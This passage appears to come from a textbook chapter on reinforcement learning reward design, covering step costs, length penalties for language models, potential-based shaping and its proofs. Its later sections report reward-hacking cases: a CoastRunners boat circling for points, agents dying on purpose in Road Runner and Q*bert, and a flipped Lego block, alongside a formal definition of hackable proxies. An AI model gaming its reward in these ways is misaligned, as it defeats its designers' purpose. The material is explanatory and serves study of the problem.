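Training programs can also introduce a false ending by treating a time limit as a termination. As described earlier, they can correct this by still counting the estimated future rewards at the cut-off. Leaving those rewards out distorts the effect of both step costs and alive bonuses.

Suppose an agent stands in one place for a whole episode of T steps and earns r at each. Pardo and colleagues point out that if the agent cannot see how much time is left, it experiences the time limit as a 1-in-T chance of termination at every step. Its estimated value is then

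V = r / (1 − γ(1 − 1/T)),

although the correct value is r/(1 − γ). With γ = 0.99 and T = 50, an agent that pays 1 per step learns a value of −34 when the correct one is −100. With an alive bonus of 1, it learns 34 instead of 100. The mistake makes endless wandering seem cheaper than it is and reduces the hidden penalty for falling. With T = 1,000 the estimates are about −91 and 91, so the error is much smaller.

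Pardo and colleagues tested the correction on a grid in which every step gave a reward of -1 and the time limit was 200 steps. The agent learned from a replay buffer, a store of its past experience. When the program treated time limits as terminations, larger buffers made learning much slower. As the agent improves, it tends to be in different places when time runs out, so old records in the buffer become misleading. With the correction, the agent learned much faster and buffer size hardly mattered.

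When the deadline is real, an agent that can see how much time remains may take more risks even without a step cost. In another test by Pardo and colleagues, a car in a slow queue was nine places from its exit. Staying in the queue moved it forward half the time. Overtaking moved it forward 80% of the time but carried a 10% risk of a collision, which ended the episode. The only reward was 1 for reaching the exit.

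With unlimited time, the optimal policy is never to overtake. With nine steps left, the car has to advance on every step to reach the exit. Overtaking each time succeeds in about 13% of attempts, compared with 0.2% for staying in the queue, so the optimal policy is to overtake. Agents that could see the remaining time learned to adapt in this way, while the others settled on fixed mixtures of waiting and overtaking that depended on the random starting point of their training. A designer who considers a collision worse than missing the exit would have to add a safety penalty, since this reward gives 0 for both.

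### Length penalties for language models

When a language model writes a response, each step is a token, which is a word or part of a word. Tokens cost money and take time to generate, but using more of them also improves accuracy. According to *Exstill* (2026), raising DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash's effort setting from 25 to 100 increases its average score on eight reasoning tests from 67.1% to 76.3% but takes about 2.5 times as many tokens. Developers therefore add length penalties in training to discourage tokens that contribute little.

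The simplest version is a step cost. *Batched Contextual Reinforcement II* (2026) writes it as

reward = accuracy − λL,

where L is the number of tokens and λ the cost of each. This creates the same incentive to quit as a robot's step cost. If λ is 0.0001, a response of 5,000 tokens costs 0.5. A model that could give up immediately for a reward of about 0 would do best to attempt such a problem only if its chance of success was above one half.

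*Not All Tokens Matter* (2025) argues that any fixed penalty makes the model stop reasoning too soon. The best length under the formula is the point where one more token adds only λ to expected accuracy, so accuracy is still rising when the model stops. The paper proposes rewarding longer responses early in training and penalising length only after accuracy has levelled off.

The Kimi Team's technical report, *Kimi k1.5* (2025), gives a more elaborate formula. The team noticed that responses became much longer during reinforcement learning. This improved the model's results but made it more expensive to train and use, and the team says that people often dislike such overthinking. For each problem, the program samples several responses and gives each a length score:

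length score = 0.5 − (length − shortest length) / (longest length − shortest length)

A correct response receives this score. An incorrect response receives the score only if the score is negative, and otherwise receives 0. The program multiplies the result by a weight and adds it to the reward for correctness. If three correct responses have 1,000, 2,000 and 3,000 tokens, they score 0.5, 0 and −0.5. Three incorrect responses of the same lengths score 0, 0 and −0.5.

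The formula compares responses only with others to the same problem, so a hard problem incurs no extra penalty for needing longer responses overall. It also limits the penalty. If a correct answer earns 1 and the weight is below 2, even the longest correct response earns more than a short wrong one. But a long attempt with a small chance of success can still earn less on average than a quick wrong answer. The team found that the penalty could slow early training, so they proposed starting without it and adding it later.

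The long-reasoning version of Kimi k1.5 scored 77.5% on the 2024 AIME and 96.2% on MATH-500, a generally easier set of mathematics problems. The short-reasoning version scored 60.8% and 94.6%, a much larger drop on the AIME. These figures do not isolate the effect of the length penalty, because the short-reasoning version combined several techniques.

*ExpThink* (2026) compares penalties of different strengths more directly, using a 1.5-billion-parameter model. A correct but long-winded answer earned only a fraction of the full reward. When the fraction was 0, such an answer earned no more than a wrong one, and the model learned to give very short responses and became less accurate. With a fraction of 0.5, it scored 82.2% on MATH-500, using 1,417 tokens on average. Raising the fraction to 0.7 improved accuracy by 2 to 7 percentage points on most tests but lowered it by 2.9 points on one.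 It also made responses more than 50% longer.

A fixed length limit produces a similar trade-off. *DLER* (2025) describes the simplest form, in which any response over the limit earns 0. It reports an excellent balance of accuracy and length when the rest of the training suits the limit, but warns that length penalties can worsen the loss of accuracy when developers train an already strong model on a small data set. In *Batched Contextual Reinforcement* (2026), accuracy on MATH-500 was 86.6% with the tightest token budget and 88.8% with the loosest.

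Other methods try to penalise only unnecessary length. The survey *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) describes one that estimates a problem's difficulty from the proportion of sampled answers that are correct, then penalises length more heavily on easy problems. *Batched Contextual Reinforcement II* gives the model several problems with one shared budget, so extra reasoning is a disadvantage only when it leaves too little room for another answer. The training described in *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026) reduces the reward for correct answers that contain many phrases such as "wait" and "hmm". It exempts mathematics and reasoning tasks, where such phrases may be a legitimate part of the work. On other tasks, a model could in principle avoid the penalty by rambling without these phrases.

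Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes combining a penalty proportional to response length with an adjustable token budget. An effort setting determines how many tokens the model can use. If the model exhausts this budget, the response ends and earns nothing for correctness, so the limit is part of the task. The program instead discards a response that exceeds a time limit, because that limit exists only to keep training moving. After reinforcement learning, the model could match its earlier performance on software tasks with fewer tokens, and it still benefited from larger budgets. The length penalty probably contributed to the savings, but the same training also made the model better at solving the tasks.

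## Extra rewards for progress, and when they leave the goal unchanged

Since a step cost gives the agent no direction, many designers add a shaping reward for progress. Randløv and Alstrøm (1998), in *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, trained an agent to balance a simulated bicycle and then ride it to a particular place. In their first experiments, they rewarded the agent for riding towards the goal but did not penalise it for riding away. The agent rode in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres around its starting point. On each lap it earned rewards while it was getting closer to the goal, and lost nothing while it was getting further away. (A boat in the game *CoastRunners* later circled for points in a similar way.)

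A small example in Klassen's (2016) lecture slides, *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, shows why an agent can gain reward by circling. Four places in a row lead to a goal. Each move along the row, forwards or backwards, earns −1, and the last move, from the fourth place to the goal, earns 100. With these rewards and no discounting, going straight from the first place to the goal returns 100 − 3 = 97, and every detour of one step forward and one step back lowers the return by 2.

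Now the designer adds 3 to the reward for each forward move along the row. A forward move then earns 2 and a backward move still earns -1, so going forward and back earns 1. Going straight to the goal returns 106. Going back and forth 107 times returns 107, and the agent can continue indefinitely. Without discounting, no goal reward is large enough to prevent this.

Discounting prevents circling only if γ is low enough. In this example, circling becomes better than going to the goal once γ exceeds about 0.995. A designer who raised γ from 0.99 to 0.999 to make a distant goal count for more would therefore cause circling.

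In the example, the designer can fix this by subtracting 3 for each backward move. Going forward and back then gives a total of 2 − 4 = −2, the same as before the designer added the extra reward.

### Potential functions

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, turned this remedy into a general rule. The designer first chooses a potential function Φ, which assigns a number to each state. When the agent moves from state s to state s′, it receives the shaping reward

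F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

in addition to the task's own reward. In the example, the potentials of the four places are 0, 3, 6 and 9. For a delivery robot, the potential might be minus the distance to the address. The agent earns a reward for moving to a state with a higher potential and pays it back if it returns.

The γ in the formula is easy to leave out, but it matters when the task has discounting. Suppose γ is 0.99 and the designer pays Φ(s′) − Φ(s) instead. An agent that moves from potential 0 to potential 3 and back receives 3 and then −3, but the second reward counts for only −2.97, so the loop gains 0.03. The simplified formula is equal to

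[γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)] + (1 − γ)Φ(s′),

which is the correct shaping reward plus a small bonus for being in a state with a high potential. At γ = 0.99, this bonus is 1% of the potential at each step.

### Why the best policy stays the same

One proof adds up the shaping rewards over an episode. For an episode of three steps through the states s₀, s₁, s₂ and s₃, the discounted total is

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)].

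The terms in Φ(s₁) cancel, as do the terms in Φ(s₂), which leaves γ³Φ(s₃) − Φ(s₀). A sum that collapses in this way is called a telescoping sum. Grześ (2017), in *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning*, writes the result for an episode of N steps as

shaped return = original return + γᴺΦ(s_N) − Φ(s₀).

The last term depends only on where the episode starts, so no action can change it. If the task never ends, the term γᴺΦ(s_N) shrinks to zero as N grows, provided γ is below 1 and the potentials are bounded. If the task ends, the designer can remove this term by giving every final state a potential of zero. Either way, shaping changes the return of every policy by the same amount.

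The order of all policies therefore stays the same, as well as the identity of the best one. A policy whose expected return is 1 point below the optimum stays 1 point below it. (For the same reason, this kind of shaping cannot add a preference for safety that the task's own reward lacks.)

With the goal's potential set to zero, the three forward moves between the four places on the way to the goal earn 2 each, and the last move earns 100 − 9 = 91. The total is 97, the same as without shaping. Klassen's slides give the goal a potential of 9 instead, which raises the total to 106. This is harmless here because there is only one goal and no discounting, so every successful ride gains the same 9 points.

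A second proof, which Klassen also presents, uses Q-values. The optimal Q-value Q*(s, a) is the expected return from taking action a in state s and acting optimally afterwards. Q-values satisfy the Bellman equation,

Q*(s, a) = E[R + γ max Q*(s′, a′)],

where R is here the reward for the step, E is the average over possible next states s′, and the maximum is over the next actions a′. Subtracting Φ(s) from both sides, and both adding and subtracting γΦ(s′) on the right, gives

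Q*(s, a) − Φ(s) = E[R + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) + γ max (Q*(s′, a′) − Φ(s′))].

Since γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) is the shaping reward F, Q*(s, a) − Φ(s) satisfies the Bellman equation for the shaped task. With discounting, that equation has only one solution, so Q*(s, a) − Φ(s) gives the shaped task's optimal Q-values. In each state, shaping subtracts the same Φ(s) from every action's Q-value, so the best action remains the best.

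This proof also suggests that the optimal value of each state would make a good potential Φ(s). With that choice, every state in the shaped task has an optimal value of zero, and the agent only has to learn which actions have an immediate reward of zero. A designer who already knew the optimal values would have little need to train an agent, but a rough estimate may be available.

Ng and colleagues tried such estimates on a grid where each move gave a reward of −1 and went in the intended direction 80% of the time and in a random direction otherwise. They estimated that the agent would make about 0.8 squares of progress per move, so they set the potential to minus the distance to the goal divided by 0.8. In a second grid, the agent had to visit four numbered flags in order before going to the goal. The potential there depended on how many of these five stages the agent had completed. If the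 whole journey is estimated to take 40 steps, the potential starts at −36 and rises by 8 with each flag.

### Other forms of shaping

Ng and colleagues also proved a converse. If a shaping reward for moving between states does not have the form γΦ(s′) − Φ(s), there are environments in which it makes a worse policy optimal. This holds only if the designer assumes nothing further about the environment. Bahrpeyma (2026), in *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, warns that the converse does not mean every other form of shaping is harmful. Another form may be safe in a particular task, depending on how that task works.

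According to Grześ, a shaping reward is harmless in such cases if its expected value is the same for every action in every state. As with adding a constant to every reward, this fails when episodes can differ in length. To use this condition, the designer must know how likely each action is to lead to each new state, which is often unknown in tasks that call for reinforcement learning.

Müller and Kudenko (2025), in *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, point out that a constant reward k at every step is the same as potential-based shaping with a potential of −k/(1 − γ) in every state. This does not hold at a final state, because its potential has to be zero. Potential-based shaping would give the agent a reward of k/(1 − γ) for ending the episode, but an alive bonus does not, which is another way to see why Hopper's bonus penalises falling.

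### Shaping as a better starting guess

Many algorithms store an estimated Q-value for each action in each state and correct it after every step. The algorithm called Q-learning moves the old estimate part of the way towards

reward + γ × (highest estimated Q-value in the next state).

In *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, Wiewiora (2003) compared two learners. One receives potential-based shaping rewards. The other receives none, but its initial Q-values in each state s are higher by the potential Φ(s). Wiewiora proved that if both have the same experiences, every update changes their Q-values by the same amount.

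For example, suppose the agent moves from a state with potential 3 to one with potential 6, with a step cost of 1 and no discounting, and each learner moves its estimate halfway to its target. The first learner starts with estimates of 0. Its target is −1 + 3 + 0 = 2, so its estimate rises by 1, from 0 to 1. The second learner starts with estimates of 3 and 6. Its target is −1 + 6 = 5, so its estimate also rises by 1, from 3 to 4.

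The second learner's estimates remain higher by Φ(s) for every action in the state, so the two learners behave identically if they choose actions by comparing estimates. The usual methods do this, including ε-greedy selection, in which the agent takes the action with the highest estimate except for occasional random choices.

In a small task with a table of Q-values, a designer can initialize the table to Φ and leave the rewards unchanged. The equivalence also explains how shaping can speed up learning and still preserve the best policy. A good potential acts as a better initial guess, which experience eventually overrides, and a bad potential acts as a bad one. Wiewiora cites earlier work showing that if the initial estimates are too low, the time to first reach a goal can grow exponentially with the size of the task. In tasks without randomness, starting with estimates that are too high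 avoids this.

Bahrpeyma notes that the equivalence does not automatically extend to neural networks. There is usually no simple way to start a network at chosen values, and correcting its estimate for one state also changes its estimates for others. Shaping rewards are therefore still useful in large tasks, but their effects are harder to predict.

### Potentials at the end of an episode

The proof by telescoping leaves one term that the agent can influence, γᴺΦ(s_N), the potential of the state where the episode ends. Grześ shows what can go wrong if that potential is not zero. An agent has two actions, each of which ends the episode. One leads to a worthless state with a reward of 0 and a potential of 1,000. The other leads to a good state with a reward of 100 and a potential of 10. The starting state has a potential of 0, so the shaped returns are

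- 1000γ for the worthless state;
- 100 + 10γ for the good state.

The worthless state gives the higher return when 990γ > 100, or γ > 10/99, which is about 0.1. Almost all discount factors used in practice are higher. At γ = 0.99, the worthless state returns 990 and the good one returns 109.9.

If both final states have a potential of zero, the returns are 0 and 100 again. Grześ had earlier proposed a different fix, giving no shaping reward on the last step. He found that this only moves the problem back by one step, because the agent then keeps the potential of the state just before the end.

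The same mistake can offset most of a safety penalty. In the delivery robot example with R = 10, c = 0.1 and P = 5, the safe route returns 9.0 and the short route 8.85. Suppose the designer adds a potential that rises from 0 at the depot to 4 beside the address. The designer sets the potential to zero on delivery but leaves it at 4 when the robot hits a person beside the address. The robot then keeps the 4 points it earned for getting close, so the penalty and the potential together reduce its return by 1 point instead of 5. The short route now returns 9.05, so the optimal policy takes it.

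Agents that learn together can be misled in a similar way. Grześ describes a game in which two agents make two moves and then both receive 10, 9 or −10. In the original game, the −10 outcome is not an equilibrium, because at least one agent could do better by changing its own choice. Giving that final state a large enough potential makes it an equilibrium, so the agents could settle on the worst outcome.

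Grześ sets the potential to zero wherever a training episode stops, including at a time limit. This is correct if the program counts rewards only up to the cut-off. A program that bootstraps at a truncation, as described earlier, adds an estimate of the rewards that would have followed. Shaping has already lowered that estimate by the next state's potential, so the program must keep that potential in the extra reward for the two to cancel.

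### Why shaping may not help

A guarantee that shaping preserves the best policy covers only the result of successful learning, not how long learning takes or what the agent does in the meantime. A potential based on straight-line distance, for example, might draw the delivery robot to the short route early in training. With P = 5, the safe route is still optimal, but the robot may hit more people before it learns this, and if training stops early it may never learn it. Bahrpeyma's survey finds only partial theoretical results on when shaping speeds up learning. According to one of them, if shaping leaves few decisions between an action and the next informative reward, learning time can depend on the size of a small critical part of the task instead of the whole task.

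Müller and Kudenko's 2025 experiments show that shaping can fail even when the potential is the optimal value of each state. On a 25-by-25 grid, this potential gave the best action in each state a shaped reward of 0 and every other action less. Yet agents whose Q-values started at −1 or 1 did not learn the task within 100,000 steps. An agent that started at 0 learned quickly but took longer to become reliable, and the best results came from a starting value 0.01 away from zero.

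The first update explains why. If all Q-values start at the same number, an action's estimate rises only when

shaped reward > (1 − γ) × starting Q-value.

With a starting value of −1 and γ = 0.99, the right-hand side is −0.01. A slightly wrong action that earns −0.005 passes this test, so the agent repeats it. With a starting value of 1, the right-hand side is 0.01, and even the best action fails. The agent then has to try all the actions many times before it can rank them.

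Multiplying the potential by a larger number does not solve this, because the agent's reward for stepping into the goal is the goal reward minus the potential of the state it leaves. With a goal reward of 1 and a potential of 5 beside the goal, that step earns −4. The agent has already received the 5 points, so the total is correct, but early in training the negative reward discourages it from entering the goal. If the other steps earn 0 and the Q-values start at 0, the potentials have to stay between 0 and 1.

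Müller and Kudenko instead shift all potentials except those of final states by the same amount. The shift is b/(γ − 1), which adds b to the reward at every step except the last. They choose b so that an ordinary step with no change in potential leaves the initial Q-values roughly where they are:

b = (1 − γ) × starting Q-value − ordinary step reward.

They tested this on a smaller set of problems with known answers. On a grid with a reward only at the goal, agents learned the task within 250,000 steps when b matched the starting Q-values, and failed with the other values tested. In Mountain Car, where a car must rock back and forth to get out of a valley and each step costs 1, the formula gives b of about 1. That value produced the best policies, and the only other value that reliably solved the task was b = 0. In Cart Pole, where the agent balances a pole on a moving cart and earns 1 per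 step, shaping helped when b was zero or negative, but with a positive b, agents scored close to zero.

The shift can create a new problem at the end of an episode. On a version of the grid with a step cost of 1 and γ = 0.95, matching b lowered the potentials by 20. Ending an episode anywhere, including at the time limit, could then earn a large positive shaping reward. Some agents learned the task very quickly, but others kept returning to a square where an earlier episode had run out of time. Those agents should eventually find the goal with unlimited training, but they did not find it within the experiment.

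Discounting can also make the shaping reward negative for small improvements. At γ = 0.99, an agent that moves from potential 10 to potential 10.05 receives 0.99 × 10.05 − 10 ≈ −0.05. The potential has to rise by more than 0.1 for the shaping reward to be positive. Müller and Kudenko reduce this problem with potentials that grow exponentially, so that each improvement is a fixed percentage of the current potential. But for any continuous potential, some improvements are too small to receive a positive reward.

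### A test on a humanoid robot

Most early tests of potential-based shaping used grids or other simple tasks. *Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards for Learning Humanoid Locomotion* (Jeon, Heim and colleagues, 2023) compared potential-based shaping with ordinary shaping on a simulated running robot, the MIT Humanoid. The policy controlled ten leg joints and had to follow speed and turning commands. The basic reward favoured following them accurately, penalised jerky movements and high forces, and subtracted 100 for failures such as tipping too far.

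The researchers trained the robot with three sets of rewards:

| Rewards | Upright posture | Body height near 0.6 m | Joint positions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic only | none | none | none |
| Direct shaping | weight 5 | weight 2 | weight 1 |
| Potential-based shaping | weight 1 | weight 1 | weight 1 |

Direct shaping rewarded the robot at every step for how good its posture was, while potential-based shaping rewarded it only for changes in posture. The researchers first adjusted the weights by hand until each version ran reasonably well, then trained each version ten times. Every run used 4,096 simulated robots and took about half an hour. To keep the comparison fair, they judged all three versions by the basic reward alone.

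Potential-based shaping sped up learning only slightly. Its main advantage was that the weights mattered much less, which made the rewards easier to tune. This is plausibly because, in theory, doubling a direct reward for upright posture changes how much speed the robot should give up for better posture, but doubling a potential does not.

Jeon and colleagues found that the γ in the shaping reward made learning unstable, so they replaced it with 1 there and kept γ = 0.99 in the learning algorithm. The strict guarantee no longer holds, because this change adds a bonus of 1% of the potential at each step, as calculated above. Since the upright-posture potential is at most 1, the bonus is at most 0.01 per step, compared with up to 5 per step under direct shaping. The change to the task is therefore small, and may be acceptable in exchange for stable training.

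### Bonuses for exploring

Some shaping rewards depend on the agent's past experience as well as its current state. Agents that explore *Montezuma's Revenge*, for example, often receive a bonus for unfamiliar situations, which shrinks as those situations become familiar. Such bonuses can distract an agent from its task. In one known failure, an agent stays near a source of random changes, such as a television showing static, because the changes never become predictable. In *Montezuma's Revenge*, agents have learned to take risks around the game's skulls to earn the bonus.

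One way to restore the guarantee is to give the bonuses during the episode and subtract them all at the end. Forbes, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Action-Dependent Optimality-Preserving Reward Shaping*, found that this fails in long games. Discounting shrinks the final subtraction, as it does a distant goal reward, so the amount subtracted must grow exponentially with the delay. At γ = 0.99, it reaches about 23,000 times the bonus after 1,000 steps. They trained one agent with each version of this method, and none scored a point. Subtracting each bonus one step after giving it worked better, but still did worse than never subtracting it.

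The ADOPS method changes a bonus only when it would reverse a preference set by the task's own reward. It keeps separate estimates of future task rewards and future bonuses. Suppose that in some state, the current policy can expect 6 points from the task and 1 from bonuses, or 7 in total. Another action would bring 5 from the task and 3 from bonuses, or 8 in total. This action is worse for the task but better overall, so ADOPS lowers its bonus by slightly more than 1. If an action is at least as good for the task as the current policy but worse overall, ADOPS raises its bonus. All other bonuses stay the same.

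This allows shaping that Ng and colleagues' formula excludes, because the total bonus can depend on what the agent does. It does not contradict their converse, because the program uses information about the particular task. The guarantee assumes that the algorithm does not settle on a policy that changing a single action would clearly improve. In practice, it also depends on the accuracy of the program's estimates, which are poor early in training.

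Forbes and colleagues therefore also tested a version that starts with the plain bonus and phases in the corrections. In 20 runs of each method on *Montezuma's Revenge*, this version scored higher than the plain bonus, with p = 0.038 (a difference this large would arise by chance about 4% of the time if the methods were equally good). This is modest evidence from one game. The difference was much clearer against a third method, PIES, which gradually reduced the bonus to zero by the middle of training. PIES did well at first, but its scores fell sharply as the bonus disappeared and never recovered. Fading out a shaping reward removes its influence on which policy is best, but the agent may still need the bonus to keep finding rewards.

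### Potentials from vision-language models

Designing a potential usually requires knowledge of the task. In 2026, Müller and Kudenko used a vision-language model, which accepts both images and text, to create one automatically. Their program collects images of a robot at work and gives the model two at a time, with a short description of the goal. The model selects the image that looks closer to success. The program uses these choices to train a network that scores single images, then converts each score into a potential between 0 and 0.9, which keeps it below the goal reward of 1.

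The potential changes during training as more answers arrive. Devlin and Kudenko (2012) showed that changing potentials can preserve the best policy if each shaping reward uses the old potential for the state the agent leaves and the new one for the state it enters. Müller and Kudenko's program instead recalculates all stored rewards with the latest potential. Bahrpeyma explains that this is sound in a different sense, because the learner faces a series of shaped tasks that all have the same best policy. The theory does not settle whether the learner learns well while the rewards keep changing.

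The researchers tested the method on seven simulated robot-arm tasks, with five training runs for each. They used small models with 8 or 16 billion parameters. For comparison, they trained agents that received the network's score directly as an extra reward. The table shows how often the models' answers were correct on sample images, and how each kind of shaping compared with the goal reward alone.

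| Task | Correct answers | Score used as a potential | Score used directly as a reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Press a button | 59% | better | hindered learning |
| Open a window | 55% | better | better |
| Open a drawer | 48% | slightly better | worse |
| Open a door | 49% | slightly better | worse |
| Open a microwave | 75% | better | better |
| Turn on a burner | 70% | better | hindered learning |
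| Turn on a light | 60% | better | hindered learning |

Always choosing the first image would be correct 49.5% of the time, so the answers for the drawer and the door were no better than chance. The model for the first four tasks also chose the second image at least 80% of the time. Scores based on such answers can change which policy is best if they are used directly as a reward, but they can only help or delay learning if they are used as a potential. On the button task, the agent learned faster with the learned potential than with a detailed, hand-designed reward.

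The answers were most accurate for the microwave, burner and light tasks, but agents learned these tasks more slowly and less reliably than the button and window tasks, probably because the robot and its surroundings were more complex.

To isolate the effect of wrong answers, Müller and Kudenko replaced the model on the door task with a program whose error rate they could set. They ran each setting 20 times. Shaping made learning more efficient when at least 60% of the answers were correct. When most answers were wrong, agents did worse at first than with the goal reward alone, because the potential steered them away from the door's open position. But even when every answer was wrong, the agents learned to open the door. The researchers suggest that a misleading potential may at least have made the agents explore more.

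## Game scores and other stand-ins for the goal

The designer of a video-game agent does not have to write a reward, because the game already keeps a score that a program can read at every step. In most games the score is also dense, with points for each pellet eaten or enemy shot, so an untrained agent soon earns some. *Montezuma's Revenge* is an exception. The score usually rises with good play, because the game's designers meant it to. Researchers can therefore run one training program on dozens of games without defining success for each.

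A game score used as a reward is a proxy reward, a measurable quantity that stands in for what the designer wants. Most human players want to score points, but they also want to finish the race or see the next level. An agent trained on the score learns to finish only if finishing earns points.

### CoastRunners

The best-known failure of a game score comes from *CoastRunners*, a boat-racing game. According to OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016), most people understand the aim as finishing the race quickly, preferably ahead of the other boats. However, the game gives points only for hitting targets along the route, not for progress around the course. OpenAI's researchers assumed the score would still reflect the aim of finishing and included the game in an internal benchmark (a standard set of tests) for racing games.

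Their agent found an isolated lagoon with three targets that come back after a boat knocks them over. It turned in a large circle, timing its movement to hit the targets just as they reappeared. It repeatedly caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way along the track. On average, it scored 20% higher than human players, and higher than a boat could by completing the course normally.

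The learning algorithm had worked correctly, because circling was the better policy for this reward. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose each target is worth 1 point, the course takes 300 steps and has 40 targets, and a circle in the lagoon takes 20 steps and hits 3 targets. Circling earns 0.15 points per step and racing about 0.13. If the game stops after 600 steps, a boat that circles the whole time scores 90, and one that goes straight to the finish scores 40. A bonus for finishing might not be enough to make going straight to the finish the better policy.

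Now the designer adds 10 points for finishing. If the lagoon lies on the route, the best policy is to circle for 300 steps and then race, which earns 45 + 40 + 10 = 95. The boat finishes, but at the last possible moment, like the delivery robot that waits outside the address to collect its alive bonus. To make the boat finish promptly, the designer would also need a step cost above 0.15.

OpenAI treats the score as an imperfect proxy for winning. *Specification gaming* (Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues, 2020), a DeepMind article, describes the same points as a shaping reward that changed the optimal policy because it was not based on a potential. The two descriptions suggest different repairs. The designer should replace a bad proxy with a reward for the outcome, such as the boat's finishing time or position. If the problem is badly designed shaping, the designer can keep a reward for progress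 but base it on a potential, such as distance along the course, so that without discounting a full circle earns no net reward.

The second repair also needs a reward for the boat finishing. If the target points were the only reward and the designer reclassifies them as shaping, the task has no reward of its own, so every policy is equally good.

Krakovna and colleagues also describe a case in which the reward measured the goal itself wrongly. The designers wanted a robot arm to stack a red Lego block on a blue one, and rewarded it for the height of the red block's bottom face. The agent turned the red block upside down instead. Potential-based shaping would not help here, because the task's own reward makes flipping the block as good as stacking it.

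### Losing lives for points

In *Road Runner*, another Atari game, the player controls a bird that collects birdseed while running away from a coyote. *Trial without Error* (Saunders, Sastry and colleagues, 2017) describes an exploit that earlier researchers had found. The agent lets itself be killed at a precise moment on the first level, which makes the game repeat part of that level. It scores more points there than on the second level, which takes a long time to master.

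The *Road Runner* exploit differs from the one in *CoastRunners*, where circling earned more than any normal way of completing the course. Saunders and colleagues call the *Road Runner* exploit a local optimum, meaning that small changes to the agent's behaviour lower its score even though a very different policy might raise it. An agent that had mastered the second level might have no reason to die on the first. A score can therefore lead to bad behaviour during training even if the policy that maximises it is the one the designer wants.

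Chrabaszcz, Loshchilov and Hutter (2018), in *Back to Basics*, found a similar trick in *Q\*bert*, where the player jumps between platforms. They trained their agents with an evolution strategy, which makes random changes to a network and combines the changes that score best. One agent collected some points and then stopped trying to complete the level. It waited until an enemy was next to it and jumped off the platform. The enemy followed and died, which earned the agent enough points for an extra life, so it could repeat the trick.

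The trick works only if the episode continues after a death. Chrabaszcz and colleagues allowed this deliberately, so that agents could learn strategies that span several lives. If the program had treated the first death as the end of the episode, the agent could have killed one enemy this way and earned nothing more. The same change would remove the benefit of replaying the first level of *Road Runner*. It would not affect the boat in the lagoon, whose strategy doesn't depend on dying.

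Another of their agents found a bug in *Q\*bert* that earned it nearly a million points. The same network scored poorly in 22 of 30 test games, because the starting conditions varied and it could not always trigger the bug. Someone who watched three of the 30 games at random would have had almost a 40% chance of never seeing the exploit work.

### When a proxy can be hacked

Reward hacking is earning high reward by behaviour that defeats the designer's purpose. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, turned this idea into a mathematical definition. They compare a proxy with the true reward, which measures what the designer wants. Let J(π) be the expected return of a policy π. The two rewards are hackable if there are two policies, π and π′, such that

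J_proxy(π) < J_proxy(π′) and J_true(π) > J_true(π′).

A proxy reward and a true reward are hackable if switching from some policy π to another policy π′ increases the proxy return but reduces the true return. If no such pair of policies exists, the rewards are unhackable.

One example is a robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen. The owner values each clean room at 1. One proxy reward leaves out the kitchen, and another leaves out both the kitchen and the bedroom.

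| Rooms cleaned | True reward | Proxy for attic and bedroom | Proxy for attic only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attic | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Bedroom and kitchen | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Attic and bedroom | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| All three | 3 | 2 | 1 |

The proxy that rewards cleaning only the attic is hackable, because it gives more for cleaning the attic than for cleaning the other two rooms, although the owner would rather have the other two cleaned. The proxy that rewards cleaning two rooms is unhackable, because switching to a set of rooms with a higher proxy reward never lowers the true reward. Skalse and colleagues explain that a designer can safely leave out details only if together they matter no more than any one of the details that remain.

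Even the proxy for two rooms becomes hackable if the robot can act at random. A robot that always cleans only the attic has a proxy return of 1 and a true return of 1. A robot that always cleans the kitchen and cleans the attic 90% of the time has a proxy return of 0.9 and a true return of 1.9, so the proxy ranks the two robots in the wrong order.

Skalse and colleagues proved that this happens in general. If the agent can use any policy, including random ones, two rewards are unhackable only if they rank all policies in the same order or if one of them gives every policy the same return. Potential-based shaping meets the first condition. The proof uses the fact that a policy's expected return is a sum, over every action in every state, of the reward times the (discounted) number of times the policy takes that action there. If two rewards rank policies differently, some small change in those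 counts raises one sum and lowers the other. Considering only policies that nearly maximise the proxy does not avoid the problem, because small changes are still possible among them.

For a finite set of policies, such as all those without randomness in a small task, there is always an unhackable proxy that differs meaningfully from the true reward, as the two-room proxy does. But the designer has to find it, and neural-network policies usually include some randomness.

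The theorem rules out a guarantee against hacking, but hacking may still not occur. A proxy counts as hackable if it ranks even one pair of policies in the opposite order from the true reward, even if training would never produce either policy. Skalse and colleagues point out that a dishwashing reward would give an agent no credit for solving climate change, but that this hardly matters because an agent learning to wash dishes is very unlikely to solve it. They describe their definition as arguably too strict. They advise using learned rewards to train a policy in a controlled setting, then checking the policy itself before deploying it.

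*Correlated Proxies* (2024) defines reward hacking relative to a base policy, such as typical human driving, under which the proxy and the true reward are correlated. Hacking occurs if optimising the proxy produces a lower true return than the base policy. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) calls this definition less strict than the one by Skalse and colleagues. Under the 2024 definition, a traffic controller that did better than human drivers but fell slightly short of the best possible result would not count as hacking. If human players were the base policy and the true reward was for finishing the race, a boat that never finishes would count.

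### More capable agents and faulty rewards

In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) tested whether better agents exploit faulty rewards more. They deliberately wrote nine faulty proxy rewards for four simulated tasks: controlling self-driving cars among human drivers, setting restrictions during the COVID-19 pandemic, giving insulin to a person with diabetes, and flying a plane in the Atari game *Riverraid*.

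The proxies had three kinds of fault. Some gave the right considerations the wrong weights, such as by penalising lane changes too little. Some used the wrong measure, such as average speed instead of average commute time. One covered too small an area, measuring speed only near where cars join a highway.

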